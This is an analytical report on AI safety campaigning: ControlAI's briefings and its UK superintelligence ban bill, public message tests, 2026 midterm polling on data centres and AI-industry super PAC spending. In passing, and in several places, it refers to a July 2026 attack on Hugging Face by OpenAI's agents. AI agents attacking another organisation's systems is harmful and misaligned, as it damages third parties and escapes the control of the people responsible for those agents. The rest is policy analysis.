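Briefings cannot account for every signature either. Even if all roughly 160 meetings had been with people who had not yet signed, a 48.5% success rate would yield only about 78 supporters. At least a third of the 125 must have joined another way, and García Martínez's account suggests that colleagues persuaded some of them. Emails may have contributed to more than the 5 to 10 signatures credited to them. An MP who has heard from several worried constituents has more reason to accept a meeting, and a later signature would then be credited to the briefing.

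The comparison also changes once staff and volunteer time is counted. Three people working 150 hours a month for 16 months put in about 7,200 hours, or roughly 90 for each of the 78 supporters. At five minutes each, 10,000 emails take about 830 hours, or between 80 and 170 for each signatory. On these rough assumptions, the two methods take similar amounts of time per lawmaker. However, the staff also worked on legislation during their hours, and the email figure leaves out the work of building a mailing list with about 50,000 British subscribers. The volunteers who sent the emails cost a campaign less than policy advisors but cannot answer an MP's questions.

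Ten thousand emails is also a small test of public pressure. Spread evenly across the 650 MPs, it comes to about 15 each over many months, with no imminent vote to influence, whereas the callers in Michigan were asking about a particular bill. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another of the nine campaigns, persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs from 2005 onwards. It got 412 MPs to sign an early day motion, a formal statement of opinion, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. But that campaign had at least 120 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and climate change was already a familiar issue.

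The most serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. Neither ControlAI nor the Center for AI Policy in Washington left a random set of lawmakers uncontacted. ControlAI's success rate rose between 2025 and 2026, but over that time its staff were getting better at briefings, more lawmakers had already signed, and AI was often in the news. Nobody can tell how many of the signers would have signed a similar statement from another group, or spoken about AI without signing anything.

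### From a signature to a law

Signatures did lead to speeches in the House of Lords, which held two debates dealing with superintelligence in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records that one peer asked the government in that day's debate to recognise the extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban. The same peer spoke of a lifelong interest in the subject that had begun with a book, which suggests that a campaign can give someone already interested an occasion to speak.

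ControlAI then helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting important networks. Sobel and a cross-party group tabled it on 18 March 2026, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would have let the responsible minister order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large numbers of lives. It would also have required a report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

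By September the bill was in the House of Lords and ministers still had no such power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supports ControlAI's campaign, tabled a new amendment to give them one. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), the government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop others from developing or misusing them abroad. The reply is partly persuasive because the largest AI companies train their models elsewhere, but it is a weaker objection to shutting down a dangerous system running in a British data centre.

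The second proposal went much further. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Sobel introduced it on 8 September. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can defeat or bypass the human authorities responsible for it. It would ban developing, deploying or operating such systems, and let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" that could contribute to building them. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that ministers would have a duty to seek a global ban.

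A definition based on effects avoids the fixed computing threshold that Leicht criticises. But regulators would have to predict what a system could do before it was finished, so a lot would depend on how they chose the precursors.

The bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills share a few Fridays of parliamentary time, and very few become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November 2026 as the scheduled date for the bill's second reading, when MPs can first debate its general principles. The article predicts that the bill will go little further without government support. After the second reading, it would still have to pass committee and two more Commons stages before the Lords could consider it.

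The government has refused that support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day of the bill's introduction that ministers would consider only narrower measures. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Signing the letter was a bigger commitment than signing ControlAI's original statement, because the letter named a particular bill and put its signatories at odds with the government. But 70 lawmakers across two chambers are far short of a majority of the 650 MPs, and party managers can press members to vote against a cause they have publicly supported.

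ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but most of its effort went into backbench MPs and peers, who can propose laws but seldom pass them without ministers' support. The industry concentrated on ministers. In their assessment, lgonza and a co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. They warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Still, the figures suggest that more backbench signatures may have less effect than access to the few people who control the government's programme.

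On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the cyber bill, which was not what ControlAI had asked for. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment's purpose is to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

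Campaigners may have helped bring this about, since peers had spent weeks pressing for emergency powers. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is at least as good an explanation. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* cites that attack among the reasons for Lord Tarassenko's separate proposals to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. An amendment about investigating incidents also makes more sense as a response to the attack than as a result of a campaign to ban superintelligence.

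Burnham's language has moved closer to ControlAI's. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warns that AI systems able to build their successors without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", and promises to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI. He attributes his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. His proposed guardrails include human control, openness about risks and independent checks, but not a ban.

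MPs have continued to raise the subject. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported on 18 November that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would open a debate on it. Such a debate lets MPs get ministers' answers on the record, but only legislation can give the government the shutdown power or enact the ban.

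## What public education changes in people's beliefs

Constituents' calls and emails have changed some American legislators' votes, but few people will call about AI unless they know and care about it. Public education tries to inform people and make them care through books, films, videos, articles and talks. It has to reach people, change what they believe and make them willing to act. Some people drop out at each step, so a campaign that millions of people see can still produce very few callers.

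### Reach

The best-known recent works are Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the film *The AI Doc* (2026). Sales and ticket counts are a poor guide to their influence. Someone who buys a book about extinction may already be worried, so the sale may not change anyone's mind, but readers also repeat the argument to people who never open the book. Online video views are an even less reliable measure, because some viewers leave after a few seconds. Minutes watched are a better measure of how much of the argument people heard.

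*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists films that made the public care more about an issue, including *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and the documentaries *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Blackfish*. The list leaves out films that changed nothing, so it shows that films can raise public concern but not how often they do. *The Day After* also fits poorly with the paper's main argument that extinction is too abstract to mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions of people had lived through the Second World War. People had no comparable memory of AI when the paper was written in November 2025. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, which gives film-makers a real, though much less frightening, event to show.

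The same paper uses internet searches to measure the public's interest. The 2023 expert statement on extinction, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety received wide news coverage, yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots, including that of teenager Adam Raine. These search data suggest that expert warnings made few people curious enough to look further. They are weaker evidence about what people believe, since a person can accept a warning without searching for either phrase.

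Who passes on the message may matter as much as how many people receive it. Research on elections in the 1940s, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, found that voters took their cues mainly from opinion leaders in their own communities. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* similarly urges readers to talk candidly about their concerns with friends, family and colleagues, because people learn which views are reasonable from those they trust. If this is right, much of a book's influence comes from conversations, which sales figures don't measure.

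### Whether people change their minds

Some critics of the AI safety movement fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased hiring decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which still worried participants much more.

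This result supports the claim by Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, who told Transformer that present harms and future dangers "don't have to be played out against each other". But the experiments tested individual readers. One subject could still crowd out another in a newspaper or a legislature, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time.

*Effective AI Outreach* reports larger changes in a pilot by an advocate of public outreach. After about three minutes of reading about AI risk, 79% of participants said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of regulation. These figures are self-reported, and people who have just read a persuasive text can usually guess what its writer hopes to hear. Comparing people who read different texts, as Hoes and Gilardi did, is therefore more reliable.

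It is also easier to make people concerned about a risk than to make them treat it as a top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that society should devote far more resources to preventing human extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority. Giving participants reasons to change these judgements had little effect.

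By Coleman and colleagues' figures, the typical American would have to think human extinction six times as likely as they do now before ranking it as the top priority. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that education will put AI at the top of the political agenda. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI risk were the country's top priority, the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue it and the machines they need come from a handful of factories. Public beliefs may not have to change as much as the figures suggest, however. 80,000 Hours thinks that second or third place might be enough, and participants in the studies were judging extinction in general rather than a particular company's next model.

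80,000 Hours also describes public opinion on AI as very flexible and expects future incidents to shift it suddenly. This is compatible with the studies, because an alarming event can raise people's estimate of a danger even when arguments about its importance do not persuade them. If so, the best time for educators to reach people would be just after an incident, when they are looking for an explanation.

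### How long a change lasts, and what it costs

An opinion that fades within a week is of little use to a group preparing for the 2028 election. A study by Czarnek and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long persuasion lasts. Talking to ChatGPT about climate change reduced people's scepticism, and about 36% of that effect remained a month later. More of the effect could last for AI, where many people have not yet formed a firm opinion, but less could last for an advertisement, which does not answer a viewer's particular doubts as a chatbot can.

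Fading makes a large difference to cost. The cost of one lasting change of mind is roughly:

*total cost ÷ (people reached × share persuaded × share of the effect that lasts)*

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 advertising campaign had a budget of up to $8 million. If it spent the full amount, reached 10 million people and persuaded 2% of them, it would have persuaded 200,000 people at $40 each. If 36% of that effect remained after a month, the equivalent of 72,000 people would still be persuaded, at about $111 each.

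The budget in this example is real and the 36% comes from an experiment on another subject, but the audience size and the share persuaded are invented. Halving either one would double the cost. A campaigner also has to judge how much persuading each person is worth. Humans in Control, which is organising in early primary states, would presumably pay more to persuade a voter there than one in a state that votes after the nomination is settled.

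### Which messages make people willing to act

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages covered children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, with three messages on each theme. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

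Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces respondents to choose, whereas a rating scale lets them call every message important. A message's score rises when respondents choose it as the most compelling and falls when they choose it as the least compelling. A score of zero means they made both choices about equally often.

Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.

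Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged zero. Poor wording could also have lowered the result for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

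MaxDiff scores also measure only how compelling respondents found each message relative to the others, so a persuasive message can still come last. The test therefore cannot show how many people a message about extinction would persuade, or whether one about jobs would lead anyone to phone a legislator. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own with politics, and they often thought it was their responsibility to retrain.

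Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a preregistered trial in March 2026. The researchers recorded their plan before collecting results, which gave them less freedom to pick out favourable ones afterwards. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI's harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the group says it tested 11 arguments. Environmental damage ranked first among them and extinction last.

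| | Seismic and partners | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 American adults | 3,467 British adults |
| Task | Choose the most and least compelling messages | Read about harms, then answer questions about acting |
| Environment | Not among the themes | 100, the highest score |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children or relationships | Children second of six | Relationship harms 38 |
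| Extinction | Last of six | 14, the lowest score |

Social Change Lab's scores are points on an index, so extinction's 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. Since the strongest argument scored exactly 100, the other scores are best read as comparisons with it. A score of 14 would mean about one-seventh of the strongest argument's effect only if a score of zero meant no effect.

The number of participants also limits how precisely the arguments can be ranked. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal, about 315 people read each argument. If a quarter of people sign a petition, two equally persuasive arguments would differ by five percentage points or more by chance about one time in seven with groups of that size. The gap between the environment and extinction arguments is therefore more reliable than the order of any two arguments with similar scores.

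Extinction was a weak opening in both tests, but a different argument came first in each. Jobs came first for Trippenbach and colleagues, who did not test the environment, the argument that came first in Britain. Social Change Lab tested harm to relationships but did not focus on children. A campaigner who took the winner of either test as the best message would overlook a strong candidate from the other.

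### From willingness to action

By the end of Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a statement of intent, although it takes very little effort when the petition is offered during a survey. The figure covers all participants, so it does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

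People's worries are an unreliable guide to what they will do. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, and infers that warfare is the issue most likely to start a protest movement. But when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, the environment came first. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, researchers had chatbots try to change both opinions and behaviour. The chatbots raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes correlated with the effects on behaviour. A video that changes many opinions might therefore prompt fewer people to act than a less convincing one.

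People are not very good at predicting what will persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of climate messages with more than 350,000 Facebook users. Focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, but messages that urged people to act did better in the trial. This matters for the American test of AI messages, which relied entirely on respondents' judgements of what they found compelling.

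Social Change Lab reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. Campaigners should be careful about concluding that they need to make people angry, because the researchers could randomly assign the arguments but not the emotions. People already inclined to protest may also be quicker to anger.

The people who ran these tests have commitments that could bias the results. Staff from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper on the American test, and they argue from the start that the public needs to be mobilised. Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion and its director was head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund.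 A result that favours environmental arguments could still be right, and preregistration offers some protection against bias, but it would be worth paying for a repeat by researchers with no stake in the answer. The proposal budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, so a repeat need not be expensive.

The proposal also names the chief risk itself, which is that messages that work in an experiment may fail to mobilise people outside one.

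### Which message should come first

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with jobs and children rather than extinction. They argue that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They suggest that a phrase as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may win attention but then provoke people to dismiss it. They also think that people already in AI safety are poor judges of how well such warnings work, because they are the unusual minority whom the warnings moved to act.

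These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not examine them. Respondents may have disliked the existential risk messages because they found the danger unlikely, which would call for better evidence rather than a different subject. The British trial suggests another possibility, that people who have just read about superintelligence may not know what to do next. Social Change Lab points out that an angry resident knows where to complain about a data centre, because it needs a planning application and a water permit, which officials can refuse. 80,000 Hours tries to give its readers a way to act by pairing its warning with seven concrete projects they can help with.

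One argument for stating the extinction risk plainly is that other concerns don't clearly support the policy campaigners want. Job losses are a reason to pay for retraining, and harm to children is a reason to restrict chatbots for minors, but neither is an obvious reason to stop a company from training a more powerful model. Supporters who join because of these other concerns are easier to satisfy with the kind of weak law that Leicht warns about. *One year of PauseAI UK* favours organising large numbers of people to "boldly advocate for an AI pause", and says that public pressure might be the only way to avoid extinction.

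The message tests do not refute this argument. Trippenbach and colleagues asked about action in general, and Social Change Lab's petition was for AI regulation, which many people who oppose a pause could sign. A message about jobs might win more signatures for regulation, while a message about extinction might win more for a ban on superintelligence. Averages can also hide a small group of highly committed people. A message that fails to persuade most listeners could still be a reasonable choice for a campaign that needs a few hundred organisers, though not for one that needs a million votes.

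Trippenbach and colleagues expect the familiar concerns to create demand for structural measures against AI's risks more generally. This is most believable for safeguards that address both those concerns and other risks, such as independent testing and incident reporting. A parent who wants chatbots tested before children use them has little reason to object if the same law requires tests for loss of control. The connection is much weaker for a pause, and the PauseAI campaigner who tried to recruit artists through concerns about copyright found that few responded.

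Both tests also predate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. If extinction scored badly because it seemed remote from people's experience, it may score better now. But the attack harmed a company's systems rather than people, and may still seem less immediate than a lost job.

For now, the evidence favours opening with a familiar harm when asking the general public to support regulation. It gives much less reason to leave out extinction. A speaker at a public library can discuss jobs, children and loss of control in an hour, and if Hoes and Gilardi's result holds outside their experiments, hearing about loss of control will not make the audience care less about the other issues.

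## Whether public concern becomes political pressure

Most Americans already favour stricter rules on AI. That opinion pressures legislators only if people vote on it, or care enough to call, march or organise. The November 2026 midterm elections were the first national test of whether they do.

### How much voters care

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Some of this support may be shallow. More respondents supported regulating AI like software than supported the pause, so at least a quarter must have supported both, even though companies routinely release software without proving it safe.

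Polls on salience give lower and more varied figures. Before the election, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in importance to registered voters. The Cato Institute reports two other pre-election polls. The main accounts of the exit polls are Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, which covers NBC's results, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

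| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October | How important AI is to the respondent's vote | 44% "very important", against 84% for the economy |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The single most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| Gallup, before the election | The relative importance of 11 issues | AI and data centres came 10th |
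| NBC exit poll | How much data centres mattered to the vote for Congress | "Crucial" for 23%, a "major" factor for another 33% |
| CBS exit poll | How much AI data centres mattered to the vote | A major factor for over half |

The share of voters who care about AI therefore ranges from under 1% to over half, depending on the question. People can rate a dozen issues as very important but name only one as the most important, and agreeing that something was a major factor is easier still. The two exit polls may also share data, as NBC and CBS have pooled their exit polling in past elections. Accounts differ on whether NBC's question mentioned AI or only data centres. A voter angry about data centre construction and a voter afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

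Commentators drew opposite conclusions from these results. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes data centres as a top issue for a majority of voters. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, argues that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of that problem voters could see. Lundry's reading fits the polls better, because voters can call something a "major factor" without considering it a top issue. According to the Cato Institute, AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

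The best sign of salience would be people voting against their usual party because of AI, and there is little evidence of that. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. The survey cannot show how many people chose a Democrat because they disliked data centres and how many came to dislike data centres because their candidate did.

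The campaign group Climate Power released a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). A party can have a large lead on an issue that decides few votes, though in a close race those few can change the result. If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin would change by two percentage points.

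### Protests and ballot measures

About 300 people joined the London march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised in February 2026. Volunteer sign-ups rose after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the recent marches in London and San Francisco still drew hundreds of people at most.

Opposition to data centres spread much faster. As early as November 2025, Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's utilities, after Georgia Power had raised bills six times in two years. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025) quotes one of the winning Democrats accusing the commission of "rubber-stamping" the increases. Fortune (2025) credited the same anger with helping Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey that month. In Annenberg polling, opposition to data centres rose from 49% in early 2026 to 61% by the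 summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

Candidates noticed the public's concern about data centres. *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reports that by June, developers were building more than 200 data centres in dozens of competitive House districts. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts, which found that comments on data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026. Republicans' posts were more negative than Democrats', despite President Trump's support for the industry.

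On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side favouring restrictions won 46. Lundry, who built a website to track the measures, counts roughly 260,000 votes, 73% of them for restriction. Other counts are slightly lower because they include fewer measures. All of the measures were local, including the 21 in Ohio, so no state banned data centres that day.

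Lundry also found that support was higher for more concrete measures. The restricting side averaged 76% when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% when it did not. Advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres at all averaged 81%, and votes on particular projects averaged 79%. The restricting side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. That rule resembles what many AI safety groups want from developers, although one small town is a poor guide to how voters would treat an AI law.

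The measures reached the ballot in places where people already cared about data centres, and 260,000 votes is a tiny number compared with the more than 100 million cast in midterms. Even so, the results agree well with the national polls. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

### Why opposition to data centres grew faster

Opponents of a data centre have a specific site, a date and somebody to persuade. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them. By then the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. Wilmington residents could take part without agreeing on a theory of AI risk, and they could see whether they had won.

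A campaign for a pause on frontier AI has none of these advantages. Its supporters live far apart, the companies they oppose can ignore a town council, and nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, as Leicht points out.

Data centres also affect people who rarely think about AI. Respondents to the August survey explained their views in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Blaming data centres for higher bills is partly a simplification, since AP also attributes the increase to grid repairs and protection against extreme weather. But higher bills are easier for most people to notice than a dangerous AI model, which has no visible effect on their lives.

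This limits what AI safety campaigners can gain from the backlash. A company could answer most of those objections without making any model safer, by using less water and paying for its own power, or by building elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose local data centres, so the two concerns overlap, but the exit poll does not show that one leads to the other.

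*How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), by the political scientist Hahrie Han, offers another explanation for the difference. Han compared local branches of two national associations, some with very active members and some without, and distinguished mobilising from organising. A group that mobilises makes taking part as easy as possible and asks many people for a small act, such as signing a petition. A group that organises starts with fewer people, builds relationships among them, gives them real responsibility and teaches them to recruit others. Han found that the most active branches did both, because organising produced leaders who could then mobilise many more people.

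PauseAI's recent surge in sign-ups shows that it has mobilised people, but not how many of the new volunteers will run a local group a year later. Residents who collect signatures against a rezoning probably find organising easier, because they already know one another through schools, churches and local politics. Humans in Control plans to train volunteer leaders to build similar ties around AI, but its organisers will have to create many of those relationships from scratch.

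### How protests can change votes

Protests often take place where people already agree with the protesters, so we can learn little about their effect by comparing places with large and small protests. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to address this problem. It studied the rallies of April 15, 2009, the first nationwide protests by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, and compared counties that had the same chance of rain that day but different weather. Rain kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, so the comparison was close to an experiment.

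Places where the weather was dry had larger Tea Party rallies, and later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more conservative public opinion. They also gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 midterms. Madestam and colleagues estimated that each additional protester led to 7 to 14 additional Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

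At that rate, 300 marchers would add 2,100 to 4,200 votes. This is only an illustration, because AI safety groups don't have the Tea Party's advantages. Its supporters rallied in hundreds of places on the same day, and one of the two main parties wanted their votes. Rain may also have affected news coverage and the crowd's mood, not only attendance. The study's most useful lesson for AI campaigners is that the first rallies mattered because local groups grew out of them, which fits Han's account.

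In *Agenda Seeding*, Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests, compared with counties farther away. Nonviolent protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, led newspapers and members of Congress to talk more about civil rights. Wasow also used rainfall to estimate that the violent protests after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968 moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

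The evidence on nonviolent protests is weaker than the rainfall evidence because organisers chose where to march. Both studies still suggest that protests can change votes without first persuading a majority. But the movements involved were far larger than the AI safety movement, and many voters already considered their issues urgent.

### Two networks of AI money

The AI industry's main response to public opinion was the super PAC network Leading the Future, which wants light national rules that would replace state laws. A few months after its launch, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded a rival network called Public First. It supports transparency rules for frontier AI companies and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes overriding state laws. Both networks have separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans.

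Scripps News (2026) reports that donors gave Leading the Future $125 million. The largest include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Public First's nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. HR NEWS (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave on condition that the group not spend the money on elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because it frees other donors' money for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

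| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, as of early November | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Direct spending on primaries | $27.4 million | About $23 million |
| Direct spending on the general election by October 26 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit (2026), and Public First supplied its own total. The figure for Leading the Future's primary spending comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Subtracting that figure from the $50.7 million that The Intercept counted for both networks leaves about $23 million for Public First. The networks' totals are much larger than their direct spending on candidates, probably because the totals include issue advertising, transfers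 to other committees and spending in the last days of the campaign. Super PACs must disclose most late spending on candidates within 24 hours, but their full post-election reports were not due until December 3, so the early November totals are provisional.

Voters mostly agreed with Public First about regulation, and Public First also spent more, according to the early November totals. Both networks depended on people who make money from AI. The election is therefore hard to treat as a contest between money and public opinion.

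The Intercept found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Its reporter thought the industry had "dramatically throttled back" after seeing how voters felt about AI. That may be part of the reason, but Public First withdrew even more completely, even though public opinion was on its side. Leading the Future said it focused on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and to shape their positions on AI. This is plausible, since primary voters cannot use party labels to choose between candidates.

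### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him. He lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%.

Leading the Future could claim to have defeated its first target, but other groups also spent money on the race. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting Bores, according to the two available counts, which was more than half of its direct spending on primaries. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, who was also endorsed by Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Outside spending that helped Lasher totaled roughly $18 million,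 compared with up to $15 million for Bores. Bloomberg's money and the party's endorsements may have mattered more than the AI industry's campaign.

Bores said that the attacks "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and The Intercept reports that many observers thought they had helped him. Both claims are hard to check, since without the attention he might have finished further behind or might have won. Bores, a sponsor of AI regulation, stayed in contention despite the industry's $8 million, but he lost even though the other side spent more.

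His defeat may still deter other legislators, but two other sponsors of major state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with help from Public First.

### What the win counts leave out

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. Much of the difference could come from the races each network chose, so it doesn't show that Leading the Future had more influence. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, and many had little record on AI. A network that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money changes nothing, which is almost exactly Leading the Future's result.

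The counts are even harder to interpret because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in an election that CBS News (2026) describes as a referendum on Trump and the economy. Both networks' candidates did well or badly along with their parties. Public First's Democrats did better than its Republicans, several of whom lost. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $500,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and Lori Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost.

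The defeat of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was one of the costliest for Leading the Future's side. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on her race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, campaigned on issues including protecting children online and phone-free schools. Carson, of Public First, said Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, so the result could equally show that several million dollars cannot save a candidate from a national swing large enough to overturn that margin.

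The counts also weight every race equally, so Graham's defeat after $4.8 million in support carries the same weight as the victory of Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000. A better measure would compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates who received no money from either network. It would be best to start with primaries, because the national swing between the parties matters less there.

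### When money works

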